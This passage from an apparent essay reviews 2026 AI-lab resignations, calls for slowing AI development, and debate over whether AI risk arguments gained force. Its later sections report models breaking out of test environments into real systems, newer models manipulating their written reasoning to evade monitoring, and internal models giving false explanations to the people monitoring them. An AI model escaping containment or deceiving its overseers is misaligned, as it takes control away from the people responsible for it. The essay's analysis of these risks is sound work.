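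The claim that language models cannot reason deeply looks weaker now than when it was made. Cats may still be better at physical tasks, but a system can be dangerous on the internet without a body. LeCun's other claim, that competent engineers will build adequate controls, does not depend on how capable the systems are, and events in 2026 tested it more directly.

### Resignations and warnings in 2026

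People had left AI companies with warnings before. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a safety researcher, had left OpenAI after four years and called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble". He wrote that no lab had a solution to alignment. His warning received some attention, but because he had worked on safety, readers could discount it as the view of a specialist who thinks his own subject matters most.

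Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, from 2026, at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

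Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but want to build the technology first because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. DeepMind's founders had also accepted the argument about risk and built the technology anyway. Coxon thought that Anthropic's efforts were genuine, but he believed that without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company could responsibly build an AI that surpasses people.

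Two of Anthropic's leading safety researchers publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI before joining the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he thought the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

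If money kept people from seeing the danger, the opposite should be true, because senior employees usually own more shares. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. Marks was giving an impression, not survey results, but if he is right, money and competition do more to keep people building despite the risk than to stop them from believing in it. Marks said that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

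In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its policy a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious companies would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe. This may be correct, but any company in a race could make the same argument.

On 6 September, shortly before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist also warned about the pace of development. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, but he also wrote that OpenAI was concentrating on AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

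On 12 September Dario Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. He wanted independent auditors and international cooperation, and wanted capabilities to advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, New York Times). Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis quickly said they agreed that a slower pace was needed. Amodei thought swarms of AI agents might take over the internet within as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*).

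The following month David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also resigned. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear plants.

### Old arguments or new incidents

All of this followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. The timing supports the conclusion that these incidents changed some people's minds. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in late July calling for ways to slow down automated AI development, and OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August.

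But most of the prominent people were already worried. Coxon had moved to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious than OpenAI. In explaining why he left, he emphasised the race between companies and the steady progress he had seen in several fields. Hubinger had held his views for years. In 2016 Amodei thought it was too early to work on superintelligence directly, but he already saw long-term dangers as extreme versions of ordinary accidents. He changed his mind about how fast to go, writing in 2026 that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that investing in risk prevention was not enough.

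Pachocki gave the clearest account of his evidence. He recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results on reasoning models persuaded him that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. By 2026, internal results had led him to expect that progress could continue until AI improves itself. He also found that one of OpenAI's main safeguards was getting weaker. The company monitors the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. The incidents, which he mentioned as examples of how alignment training fails, were a small part of his case.

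Incidents also seem to have made an argument feel real to people who already accepted it. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a member of the safety community recalls reading Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. The writer found the list intellectually convincing but did little about it, and remained sceptical deep down until the Hugging Face incident.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why an incident can matter more to someone who knows the argument. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance to the theory that advanced AI will be very hard to control. If the theory is right, a model has a 50% chance of breaking out of a test in a given year, and otherwise 10%. After a breakout, the researcher should believe the theory with a probability of

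(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.05 / 0.14 ≈ 36%

A researcher who has never heard of the theory has no view of it to revise and may see only a badly secured test. The old arguments therefore influenced how people interpreted the new evidence, even if they had persuaded few researchers by themselves.

LeCun had expected competent engineers to avoid this sort of mistake, but two of the companies that had thought hardest about safety failed to contain their own models in tests. In his favour, the companies disclosed the failures, paused some of their tests and added safeguards, much as aircraft makers do after an accident. Pachocki also observed that OpenAI's agents had respected one limit during the Hugging Face incident by not trying to deceive people into helping them.

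By November the doubts had spread beyond a few named individuals. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

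Mills's sources are the closest thing to evidence about frontier engineers as a group, but they are anonymous, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. She does not say what share of the staff they represent. One researcher told her that if companies keep making models smarter, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Yudkowsky and his colleagues had written much the same in 2010. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had already produced false explanations for the people monitoring them in place of their real reasoning.
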